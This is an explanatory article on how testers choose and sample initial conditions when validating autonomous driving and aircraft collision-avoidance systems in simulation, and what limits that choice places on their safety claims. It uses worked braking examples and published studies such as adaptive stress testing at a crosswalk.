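# Sampling initial conditions to validate autonomous systems, and how far the results reach

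## Initial conditions and the claims a validation study can make

Safety validation tests whether an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, behaves safely in its intended environment. Testers typically do this in simulation, since some of the most informative tests would be dangerous on a real road. They run the system many times, each time from an *initial condition*, or start for short. This is a set of opening values, such as the car's speed, its distance from the crossing, and the pedestrian's position on the kerb. Testers commonly choose a range for each value and draw starts uniformly from those ranges, so that every value in a range is equally likely. If all the runs go well, how much the testers have learned about the system depends on the ranges they chose and on exactly what they want to claim.

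### The parts of a run

In a simulated test, a car drives down a street towards a pedestrian who steps into its lane. The *system under test* is the thing whose safety is in question, here the software that controls the brakes. The *initial conditions* are the values of all the state variables when the run begins, here the car's speed and position and the pedestrian's position and walking pace. *Disturbances* are anything random that acts on the system after that. An overview of the field by the Stanford AI Lab gives the examples of sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather. The simulator calculates where everything moves at each step.

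Finally, a study needs a rule for deciding whether a run failed. The rule can be as simple as the one in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US federal regulation on cars that brake by themselves, under which a car fails the test if it touches the vehicle or dummy pedestrian in front of it. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, use a more general rule. A function scores each completed run by how close it came to failure, and the run counts as a failure if its score reaches a set threshold.

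Suppose a car needs half a second to detect the pedestrian and then brakes at 8 m/s², and the pedestrian always steps out 20 metres ahead. From a starting speed of $v$ metres per second, the car stops after $0.5v + v^2/16$ metres. At 40 km/h it stops in 13.3 metres, but at 60 km/h it would need 25.7 metres. It can stop in time from speeds up to about 51.6 km/h. Every higher speed belongs to the car's *failure region*, the set of initial conditions from which it violates its safety requirement.

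The example so far has involved no randomness. If low sun blinds the camera for an extra half-second in some runs, the same start can lead to different outcomes. A car that starts at 45 km/h normally stops after 16.0 metres, but with glare it needs 22.3 metres and hits the pedestrian. With disturbances, each start therefore has a probability of failure, from zero to one, rather than a fixed outcome, and the failure region must include every start from which some possible disturbance leads to a collision.

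Delecki and colleagues build this separation into the probability of a whole run, $\tau$. Slightly condensed, their formula is:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} d(x_t \mid s_t)\; r(o_t, a_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, x_t)$$

The factor $p(s_1)$ is the distribution of initial states, and it appears once. The factors under the product sign repeat at each of the $T$ time steps. The first, $d$, is the likelihood of the disturbance $x_t$ and may depend on the current state $s_t$. The second, $r$, is the likelihood that the sensors then return an observation $o_t$, the system picks an action $a_t$, and the world moves to its next state $s_{t+1}$.

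Researchers differ in whether they vary the initial state, the later uncertainty, or both. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searches over noise in an autonomous truck's estimate of where the nearest vehicle is. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) takes an initial traffic state from the user and generates sensor errors that lead from that state to a collision. S-TaLiRo and Breach, two software tools that hunt for failures, search over the initial state and the later uncertainty together, according to *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025). The difference matters because a study that starts every run from the same initial state provides evidence only about that state, however many noise patterns it tests.

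Track tests on real cars show why one initial condition is too few for a validation study. For the American Automobile Association's (AAA) *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), testers drove four cars at a dummy adult crossing the road. From 20 mph, the cars avoided it 40% of the time. From 30 mph, three of the four reduced the impact speed by less than 5 mph in their first run. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports tests of newer cars in the same scenario, all at 40 km/h. At night, these cars avoided the dummy 60% of the time, while the 2019 cars never did. The tests don't show how the newer cars would perform at 60 km/h. When testers dressed the dummy in high-visibility clothing, the night-time results ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

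Testers also cannot run every initial condition, because variables such as speed and distance are continuous. They can test a grid of values instead, but the spacing matters. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) point out that a car starting 30 metres from a crosswalk may fare quite differently from one starting 40 metres away. They also note that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of starting variables. Five variables with ten values each require 100,000 runs, and twenty values each require 3.2 million, even without varying any disturbances.

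### Ranges and distributions

The *sampled range*, or support, is the set of starts the testers can draw. The *operating range*, usually called the operational design domain for road vehicles, is the set of starts and surroundings in which the system has to work. Each range has a distribution. The *sampling distribution* describes how likely the testers are to draw each start, and the *operating distribution* describes how often each start occurs in real use.

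Suppose the testers of the invented car draw speeds uniformly between 20 and 50 km/h. In the town where the car will drive, it approaches pedestrians at anything from 30 to 70 km/h. Thirty is the commonest speed there, and the frequency falls in a straight line to nothing at 70. Leaving out the glare, the two ranges compare like this:

| Starting speed (km/h) | In the sampled range | In the operating range | What the car does |
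|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | yes | no | stops in time |
| 30 to 50 | yes | yes | stops in time |
| 50 to 51.6 | no | yes | stops in time |
| 51.6 to 70 | no | yes | hits the pedestrian |

No run in the study ends in a collision, and even at 50 km/h, the highest starting speed tested, the car has a metre to spare. In the town, however, a quarter of approaches begin above 50 km/h, and about 21% of all approaches end in a collision. The study also includes runs that start between 20 and 30 km/h, although no approach in the town begins at those speeds.

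Within the overlap, the two distributions still differ. An approach at 30 km/h is one and a half times as likely in the town as in the study, and one at 50 km/h is only three-quarters as likely. The *density ratio* is how many times as likely a start is in operation as in the study. Below 30 km/h it is zero. Above 50 km/h the study's density is zero, so the ratio has no finite value and there are no runs to reweight.

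Real regulations have a milder version of the same gap. According to the eCFR text of the standard, the automatic brakes must work at any speed above 10 and below 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent. The tests against a stationary vehicle use speeds from 10 to 80 km/h if the driver does not brake, and from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver does. No test against a vehicle ahead goes above 100 km/h, so none covers the rest of the required range, up to 145 km/h. The starting conditions are also fairly orderly. When the lead vehicle is stationary, the tester holds a steady speed from the point where a collision is five seconds away, which at 80 km/h is about 111 metres. The road is dry and there is no rain or fog. The requirement itself applies only in those conditions, although people also drive in the rain.

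In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) write $p$ for the distribution in operation and $q$ for the distribution the samples come from. One of the systems they test is a neural network that looks for a runway in a camera image. Two numbers define each input, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and each run ends when the network answers. This is about as close as a real study gets to having only initial conditions and no later disturbances.

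### Three things to look for

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sort the field's methods by the task they perform. The methods treat the system as a black box: testers feed it inputs and watch what comes out, without reasoning about its internals. In the survey's notation $x$ is a sequence of disturbances, $p(x)$ its likelihood, $f(x)$ the run it produces and $\psi$ the safety property. The start isn't a separate symbol in these formulas, but it can join as one more component of $x$. The tasks are then:

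1. *Falsification*: find any $x$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$. For the invented car, a start at 68 km/h will do, and so will one at 52.
2. *Most-likely failure analysis*: among the failing $x$, find the one with the largest $p(x)$. In the town, where slower approaches are commoner, that is a start only just above 51.6 km/h.
3. *Failure probability estimation*: compute $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}]$, the average of an indicator that equals 1 when a run fails and 0 when it doesn't. For the town the answer is 21%.

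Falsification needs no distribution, which makes it attractive early on, when nobody yet has good data on how often different conditions occur. It still needs a range. A search limited to speeds between 20 and 50 km/h will never find a failure of the invented car, however good the search method is. Another drawback, according to Delecki and colleagues, is that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the failure region unexplored. Partly for this reason, Moss and colleagues prefer to estimate the failure probability, which also produces a collection of failures from which the most likely is easy to pick.

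### Three things to claim

The claims testers can make are distinct from their search method. They might claim that a failure exists, that failures are rare when initial conditions are drawn from a stated distribution, or that no initial condition in a stated set leads to failure.

A single failing run proves that a failure exists, no matter how many other runs are clean. This is because the requirement is a safety property, which Corso and colleagues define as ruling out some bad event, so one recorded collision contradicts it. A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happen, and no finite recording can refute that because the event might still occur later. The proof applies only to the simulated car, and carries over to the real one as far as the simulator is faithful. The failure matters for deployment only if its start lies in the operating range and its disturbances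 can really occur.

A claim that failure is rare holds only for the distribution of initial conditions behind it. The invented car's failure probability is zero under the testers' distribution and 21% under the town's, and both figures are correct. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyzes a less artificial case, a small race car on tracks made of straight and curved segments. When the car started on the right side of the track with probability above 0.9, its worst-case probability of error on a counterclockwise loop was extremely high. In every scenario, the strictest starting condition considered gave the lowest error probability. On some tracks a looser condition made little difference, so the size of the effect can't be known without checking.

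Better sampling of the disturbances doesn't remove this dependence. Delecki and colleagues' method biases the disturbances to make failures more frequent, then corrects for the bias. It draws every initial state from $p(s_1)$, so $p(s_1)$ cancels out of the correction. If $p(s_1)$ poorly represents real use, all of that error remains in the final estimate.

The claim that no start fails is a different kind of claim. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), which stress-tests collision avoidance on ships, states the difference formally. Let $\Phi(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{I})$ be the set of all behaviours of a model $\mathcal{M}$ over its parameters $\mathcal{P}$ and inputs $\mathcal{I}$, and let $\models \Psi$ mean "satisfies the property $\Psi$". Verification establishes $\Phi(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{P},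 \mathcal{I}) \models \Psi$, whereas testing establishes only $\Phi(\mathcal{M}, \hat{\mathcal{P}}, \hat{\mathcal{I}}) \models \Psi$, where $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{I}}$ are finite selections from $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{I}$.

If the full set is finite and nothing random happens during a run, testers can run all of it, and testing is then verification. They can't do this over a continuous range. Suppose they run the invented car at every whole number of km/h from 20 to 50, and all 31 runs are clean. A second car, identical except for a software fault that disables the brakes between 43.2 and 43.7 km/h, would produce the same results, so those results can't prove that the car under test is free of the fault. More runs only narrow the faulty band that could go undetected. A million random draws also leave gaps, but they make it very unlikely that a wide band would be missed,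 which is evidence that failures are rare. Disturbances add to the problem, because a clean run at 45 km/h without glare doesn't show what happens at 45 km/h with glare.

To close the gaps, testers need knowledge that doesn't come from the runs. If the engineers can show that a slower start never does worse than a faster one, a single clean run at 50 km/h covers every lower speed and rules out the fault between 43.2 and 43.7. Formal methods make such arguments systematically. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers them after the sampling methods. One of them, reachability analysis, works out which states a system can reach from a whole set of starts at once. Sitorus and colleagues describe formal verification as exhaustive but hard to apply to large systems, and simulation-based testing as the reverse. Exhaustive verification may not be possible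 at all for a black box.

So in practice people use a weaker standard. According to Corso and colleagues, a system is usually considered safe if no failure has been found after adequate exploration, or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. Neither condition shows that failures are absent. The Stanford AI Lab overview lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

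## How the sampled range is chosen and what it leaves out

Testers choose a range before the first run, and they can only explore what lies inside it. Engineers who test self-driving cars usually write the choice down as a *logical scenario*. In the scheme used by *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a functional scenario is a plain description, such as a vehicle cutting in ahead of the car. A logical scenario adds a set of variables $\psi_i$ and gives each one an interval:

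$$LS = \{(\psi_i, [a_i, b_i])\}$$

A concrete scenario takes one value from each variable's interval, and the simulator can then run it. Typical variables are speed, position and weather, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025).

Each variable has its own interval, so the sampled range is a box with one dimension per variable. A box is easy to sample, but its limits on one variable don't depend on the values of the others. A gap of 20 metres is comfortable for a slow car and dangerous for a fast one, yet a box that includes this gap at one speed includes it at every speed in the range.

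### The crosswalk study

Koren and Kochenderfer's 2019 study, mentioned earlier for its warning about grids, is a good example of how testers draw such a box. Search methods have moved on since then, but this way of choosing a range is still common. In the simulation, a car approaches a marked crosswalk on a neighbourhood road with one lane in each direction, and one pedestrian crosses. The speed limit is 25 mph, or 11.17 m/s. Each run lasts up to 50 time steps and begins from five values, which the program draws uniformly from these ranges:

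| Variable | Lowest | Highest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position along the road (x) | −1 m | 1 m | 0 m |
| Pedestrian's position across the road (y) | −6 m | −2 m | −4 m |
| Car's position along the road | −43.75 m | −26.25 m | −35 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0 m/s | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Car's speed | 8.34 m/s | 13.96 m/s | 11.15 m/s |

Koren and Kochenderfer list these numbers without deriving them, but the car's two ranges look like a standard start with a 25% margin in each direction. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the same scenario with a single start, in which the car is 35 metres from the crosswalk and travels at 11.20 m/s, or about 25 mph. The distance limits of 26.25 and 43.75 metres are exactly 25% either side of 35. The speed range, roughly 30 to 50 km/h, is about 25% either side of 25 mph. The numbers show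 no sign of being based on the car's stopping distance or a survey of real traffic.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Within the box, Koren and Kochenderfer looked for collisions with *adaptive stress testing*, a learned search for the most likely failure. The method comes from aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Sitorus and colleagues describe the same method in their recent work on ships. It goes like this:

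1. The simulator resets to a start.
2. At each time step, a program called the solver picks the disturbance. In the crosswalk study this is six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance, the system under test reacts, and everything moves forward one step. The simulator then reports how likely that disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.
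4. The solver receives a reward for the step.
5. After many runs, a reinforcement learning algorithm has adjusted the solver's choices towards those that earned more reward.

The reward is what steers the search towards likely failures. For a state $s$ and a disturbance $x$, Lee and colleagues define it as:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

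$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, the solver first searches for a failure and then for the most likely way to produce it. Before it finds a failure, the solver can still make progress by reducing the miss distance.

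The crosswalk version uses different numbers for the same purpose. A run that ends without a collision loses 100,000 points, plus 10,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian. Each step also loses points equal to the disturbance's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values lies from the model's expected values, in units of the usual spread. The expected values correspond to a pedestrian who holds a steady course and sensors that make no error. A collision under exactly those conditions would score zero, and collisions that require larger departures from them score lower.

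These rewards do not account for how likely the starting condition is. Lee and colleagues draw a start and keep it fixed throughout a search. The crosswalk study draws starts uniformly, which makes every start in the sampled range equally likely, so "most likely failure" refers only to what the pedestrian and sensors do after the run begins. A collision from 50 km/h ranks the same as one from 40 km/h if the pedestrian and sensor behavior is equally likely in both, regardless of how many drivers approach at each speed.

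### What the search found

Earlier solvers worked from one start at a time. To compare them, Koren and Kochenderfer cut each of the five ranges in half, giving $2^5 = 32$ bins, and ran each solver at the centre of every bin. Their new, generalised solver is a neural network that takes the start as an input. They trained it on starts drawn at random from the whole box, then evaluated it once at the 32 centres and once by sampling inside each bin and keeping the best result.

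| Solver | Starts used for evaluation | Bins with a collision, out of 32 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | centres | 21 | −145.80 |
| Feed-forward neural network | centres | 29 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent neural network, one start at a time | centres | 30 | −125.51 |
| Generalised recurrent network | centres | 25 | −98.85 |
| Generalised recurrent network | sampled within the bins | 32 | −91.67 |

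The most likely collision was not at any of the 32 centres, so testing only those points would have missed it. Koren and Kochenderfer call such a coarse grid unsafe.

The increase from 25 to 32 bins should be interpreted with care, because the generalised solver had many tries in each bin but only one at each centre. It found collisions at 25 centres, while the one-start-at-a-time network found them at 30, so at least five of those starts had a collision that the generalised solver missed. Lee and colleagues also warn that a search can miss failures. Of their 100 aircraft searches, 82 found no near-collision, either because none was reachable from that start or because the algorithm missed it, and the results don't show which.

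The best score of −91.67 may also be far from the best possible. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), Koren and Kochenderfer returned to the crosswalk and started the car at the speed limit and the pedestrian at −4 metres. They designed this start so that entirely average behaviour leads to a collision, which makes the best possible score zero. The start appears to lie inside the 2019 box. If it does, the generalised solver failed to find a far likelier collision in its training range. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that the method is prone to settling on a solution that is only locally optimal.

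In the crosswalk study, the failure search generalised. A single trained network could produce collisions from starts throughout the box, including many not used in training. The "32 out of 32" result doesn't measure the car's safety, because the solver controls the pedestrian, who can turn and walk into the car's path. The car's software was also a simple driving model that Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, built so that testing would find failures, and they say it isn't safe. Koren and Kochenderfer didn't test the car or the search from any start outside the box, such as one with the car 20 metres away or travelling at 16 m/s.

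### A failure that the box excludes

The sampled range can leave out every start from which the car is unable to stop before the crosswalk, as a calculation that is not in the study shows. Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s² without delay. From a speed of $v$ it stops in $v^2/10$ metres, so at 13.96 m/s, the highest sampled speed, it needs 19.5 metres. The nearest sampled position is 26.25 metres from the crosswalk, so even the worst case leaves almost 7 metres to spare.

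Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of the car. The car can stop in time from speeds up to about 12.2 m/s (44 km/h). From 13.96 m/s (about 50 km/h), it is still travelling at 24 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. That initial speed is within the sampled range but the distance isn't, so no number of samples will include this case.

Soon after it begins, a run in the study can resemble a start outside the sampled range, because Koren, Alsaif and colleagues made their car ignore pedestrians until they are in the road. If the car starts 26.25 metres away at 13.96 m/s and the pedestrian enters the road 0.8 seconds later, the car has only 15 metres left when it first reacts. For this car, the disturbances therefore make up for some of the missing starts.

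In every run of the study, the pedestrian can be measured from the start, when the car is at least 26.25 metres away. A better car that watched the kerb could use that warning to slow down, and might avoid a collision across the whole sampled range. It might still hit a pedestrian hidden behind a van until it was too late to stop, because the study cannot produce that kind of failure.

### Variables that testers hold fixed

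A variable that stays the same in every run has a range of one point. The crosswalk study always has one pedestrian. The road's gradient and the weather never change either, because they are not among the study's five starting variables or six disturbances. These ranges are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the table of ranges.

Fixing a variable leaves out some unusual cases, and it can also change what happens inside the box. With the same invented braking figures, if rain reduces the car's deceleration from 5 to 3.5 m/s², the car needs 27.8 metres to stop from 13.96 m/s, but the nearest start allows only 26.25 metres. A start that was safe in the dry now fails, although none of the five sampled variables has changed. The statement that every sampled start leaves room to stop was therefore true only for the dry road surface.

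The number of road users or aircraft also matters, because some failures need a minimum number. Lee and colleagues searched encounters between two aircraft and between three. When two aircraft are on a collision course, their ACAS X units exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, the units still coordinate in pairs, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level while the others fly around it. The search found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages, none gained any vertical separation, and they came dangerously close. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. Two-aircraft tests could not have revealed it, however many were run, because a unit receiving messages from only one other aircraft can't receive a conflicting pair.

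Road markings can matter just as much. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation. It passed all 50 test cases with pedestrians at a crosswalk but failed 26 of 33 with pedestrians crossing where there was no crosswalk. The two sets of starts weren't identical, but Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the software, which didn't recognise that someone away from a crosswalk intended to cross. In one failed case, which the testers had rated low-risk, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres ahead at the start, and the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s². If the tests had always included a crosswalk, as Koren and Kochenderfer's did, they would have shown no failures.

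Testers often fix the surroundings at their most common values, but the combination may match only a minority of real crashes. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, used this method with 143 recorded crashes between passenger cars in China. The resulting scenario has clear weather, daylight and a dry, straight, six-lane road with no traffic signals and nothing blocking the view. About 66% of the crashes happened in clear weather, 72% in daylight and 69% on a dry road, but only 34% happened on roads with six lanes or more, so at most about a third of the crashes can match the scenario in every respect. The tests leave out night, rain, ice and blocked views, all of which appear in Zhou's crash records.

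### Where ranges come from

Ranges for the variables that aren't held fixed usually come from one of four sources: a nominal value with a margin around it, a rule about which values are possible or sensible, records of real traffic or flights, or a benchmark that already specifies the initial conditions.

The crosswalk study used nominal values with a margin. This takes little effort, needs no data, and ensures the tests include the situation the designers had in mind. But a percentage has no connection with the point where the system starts to fail. With a 25% margin, the car's sampled positions went down to 26.25 metres. A 60% margin would have extended them to 14 metres, past the point where the invented car can no longer stop. The gaps also multiply across variables, so if the operating range is twice as wide as the sampled range in each of five variables, the sampled box contains only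 one thirty-second of the operating region.

A coverage figure doesn't show whether the sampled range is wide enough. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) varies the initial distance to a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user from 10 to 50 metres in steps of 5, which gives nine values. The more than 1,000 runs included all nine, so the reported coverage for initial distance is 100%. The formula divides the number of values tested by the number of values the testers defined. If they had started the range at 20 metres, they would have had seven values and could still have reported 100%. The figure is useful for finding gaps within the chosen range.

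#### Physical limits and other rules

Some starting conditions make no sense as tests, so testers write rules to remove them. The test generator in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) creates starts at random and discards any that break its conditions. Each vehicle must begin on the road, at a speed between a set minimum and maximum, and must be able to reach its goal without breaking a traffic rule. Vehicles in the same lane must also be far enough apart to avoid a collision. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires other vehicles to start at a safe distance from the car, but not so far away that they make the test pointless.

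Such rules are reasonable, because if two cars start in the same place, we learn nothing about the software from their collision. But the rule about safe distances also excludes real situations in which something has already gone wrong before the run begins. Another driver may have cut in too close, or the system under test may have been following too closely. A tester who only accepts starts from which the car can avoid a collision will also reject the pedestrian 15 metres ahead of a car at 13.96 m/s, though this can happen on a real street.

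Liu and colleagues state this exclusion openly. For each start, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. They drop starts that would require harder braking than human drivers managed in recorded traffic, as well as "trivial" ones that require little or no action. The remaining starts make up the Driver Licensing Test. They answer the objection with a separate test, the Driving Intelligence Test, which sends the car on whole trips through simulated traffic, where its own decisions can lead it into difficult situations. On one such trip, Autoware.Universe got stuck after another vehicle edged into a roundabout. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which testers choosing starts by hand would have been unlikely to pick.

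Dropping the trivial starts is harder to defend, since it assumes the car can handle them. Liu and colleagues themselves cite research finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The licensing test leaves out easy situations, though the whole-trip test includes them.

#### Recorded traffic and flights

Basing the range on real driving records addresses the complaint that it is arbitrary. For the cut-in part of the licensing test, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cases of one vehicle cutting in front of another from a public driving dataset. They described the start of each case by the vehicles' relative speed and the distance between them. They then built 46 test cases from the resulting distribution, spaced more closely where the risk was high. Autoware.Universe passed 32 and failed 14.

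Records leave out anything that was rare, or didn't yet exist, when someone made them. The recorded drivers are mostly human. Liu and colleagues note that autonomous cars may follow other cars at different distances than people do, and if so, other drivers will presumably cut in at different distances too. The system under test can therefore change the distribution that testers took from the records.

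Testers may also trim the data. Zhou reconstructed the moments before each crash and removed outliers "beyond the upper and lower quartiles". Taken literally, this removes half of the recorded values of each variable, although Zhou may mean a milder rule common in statistics. The remaining ranges are 9 to 16.5 m/s for the test car, 5.5 to 15.5 m/s for the vehicle ahead, and 13.5 to 32.5 metres for the gap between them. The vehicle ahead slows down at an average of at most 1.85 m/s², which is gentle compared with an emergency stop. Removing outliers can eliminate measurement errors, but in crash data it may also remove the most instructive crashes.

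Zhou then combined values from the separate ranges freely, which produced 60,480 concrete scenarios. Many of these combinations will not match any recorded crash, and the set also omits some conditions that the crash records include. Zhou's main result, that the search covered 84% of safety-critical scenarios, refers to the scenarios in this set.

Aviation has better records than most fields. Lee and colleagues drew the initial conditions for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on extensive radar data covering all US airspace. For three-aircraft encounters, they had to make up the initial conditions. They placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for its centre, and drew speed, altitude and rate of climb uniformly from preset ranges. They set the distances so that the aircraft would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened.

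In the two-aircraft searches, some near-collisions involved an aircraft turning unusually fast. The three-aircraft searches found no such near-collisions, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the circular arrangement. Without the two-aircraft results, a reader could easily have concluded that fast turns aren't a problem when three aircraft meet.

Even good records don't guarantee that every start is realistic. In one near-collision from the radar-based model, the aircraft began in a configuration so odd that Lee and colleagues couldn't tell how the aircraft would have reached it, or whether aircraft in flight generally could. A failure from a start like that may have no practical importance. Testers have to check for unrealistic starts as well as missing ones, and widening a range makes unrealistic starts more common.

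#### Benchmarks with fixed starts

Benchmarks often give every solver the same initial state. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer describe a classic example, cartpole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The initial state is $[0, 0, 0, 0]$, with the cart in the middle, the pole upright and nothing moving. A solver then looks for a sequence of sideways forces that makes the controller fail.

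Starting all the search methods from the same state is the right way to compare them, because any difference in the results must then come from the methods. But it's a poor basis for a claim about the controller, which may be unable to recover when the pole starts out leaning.

Small changes to a fixed start can alter what testers learn. In their 2020 paper on the crosswalk, Koren and Kochenderfer made the task harder by moving the pedestrian's starting position from −4 to −6 metres and removing the part of the reward that favours near misses. They also tried halving the time step. Their older solvers failed to find collisions in the harder settings, but a new one succeeded. Because they changed the start and the reward together, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the 2-metre move.

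The comparison is clearer in the earlier study by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, which used three fixed starts and found a collision from each. With a single pedestrian at −2 metres, the pedestrian walked towards the car and was to blame. The same was true with two pedestrians, one at −2 metres and one on the far side of the road. Only the collision with a single pedestrian at −4 metres exposed a fault in the car, which did not respond to someone approaching the crosswalk until that person was already in it.

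## Why the draws are uniform and when that is justified

Once testers have set the ends of each range, they must decide how often to draw values from each part of it. They commonly draw uniformly, as Koren and Kochenderfer did in the crosswalk study. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* puts a car and one other vehicle at a four-way intersection and draws each vehicle's distance and speed from its own uniform distribution.

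### Reasons for drawing uniformly

Draws are usually uniform because nobody knows how often each initial condition occurs. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) rank the ways aviation engineers can choose a variable's distribution. Real-world data come first, then data from reference simulations. Without either, engineers may make a physically motivated assumption, such as a uniform or normal distribution, followed by consulting experts or existing standards. If none of these options is available, they flag the variable as undefined. Under this ranking, a uniform distribution is a third choice, and a lack of data doesn't justify it without a physical reason.

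A more principled defence uses *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is and equals $-\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$ for a density $f$. Among all distributions on a fixed interval, the uniform one has the highest entropy, so it adds the least information beyond the two endpoints. Symmetry supports the same choice. If nothing distinguishes one part of the interval from another, swapping any two parts of equal length should leave the distribution unchanged, and only the uniform distribution has this property.

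Uniform draws are also convenient. A computer generates a random number between 0 and 1, and the tester scales it to the range. The result is easy to interpret if disturbances play no part, because the failure probability is then the share of the box that the failure region occupies. A tester looking for failures may also want to sample every part of the range equally, regardless of how often each part occurs in real traffic.

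Uniform sampling works less well when there are many variables. If the dangerous initial conditions are those where each of five variables is in the worst tenth of its range, only one draw in 100,000 will hit them on average.

Nobody measured the distribution of initial conditions. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses the same uniform ranges at the intersection and collects about 5,000 collisions from roughly 800 million simulated runs. It describes these collisions as approximately representing the system's true failure distribution. That description is fair for the simulator with those ranges, but a real intersection has its own mix of speeds and distances.

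### Uniform in which variable?

The previous section's car brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from $v$ metres per second. If an obstacle is 62.5 metres ahead, the car hits it when its initial speed is above 25 m/s.

One team draws initial speeds uniformly from 10 to 30 m/s. The system fails above 25 m/s, in a quarter of that range, so the failure probability is 0.25. Another team describes the same initial conditions by stopping distance, which runs from 10 to 90 metres, and draws that uniformly. The system now fails in 27.5 metres of the 80-metre range, so the failure probability is about 0.34.

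Both teams tested the same car over the same set of starts, and both drew uniformly. They disagree because stopping distance rises faster at higher speeds. An extra 1 m/s adds about 2 metres at 10 m/s and about 6 metres at 30 m/s. Drawing speeds uniformly therefore samples stopping distances about three times as densely around 10 m/s as around 30 m/s.

Maximum entropy can't settle the disagreement, since it leads the first team to a uniform distribution over speed and the second to one over stopping distance. Testers need some other reason to choose one variable over the other. The same problem arises with the gap to the vehicle ahead, which they can express in metres or in seconds of travel.

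The failure probability also depends on the ends of the range. If the first team extends its range of speeds down to zero, it falls from 25% to 17%, although the car is no safer. A tester who draws uniformly can always lower the failure probability by adding easy starts.

### Finding a failure region that could be anywhere

In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998) point out that an analyst studying a control system with uncertain parameters can get a failure probability of zero by giving the failure region no weight, or of one by giving it all the weight. They write that the number is meaningless without some reasoning behind the distribution.

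Their first result supplies a reason for the uniform choice. Suppose the failure region $B$ takes up a share $\sigma$ of the box, but nobody knows where it is. For any sampling distribution $G$ with a density,

$$\inf_{\text{vol}(B)=\sigma} G(B) \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; \sup_{\text{vol}(B)=\sigma} G(B)$$

The left side is the probability of drawing a failing start if the failing region is where $G$ draws least often, and the right side is the probability if it is where $G$ draws most often. Under uniform draws, both equal $\sigma$. Under any other distribution, the probability is lower than $\sigma$ for some position of the region.

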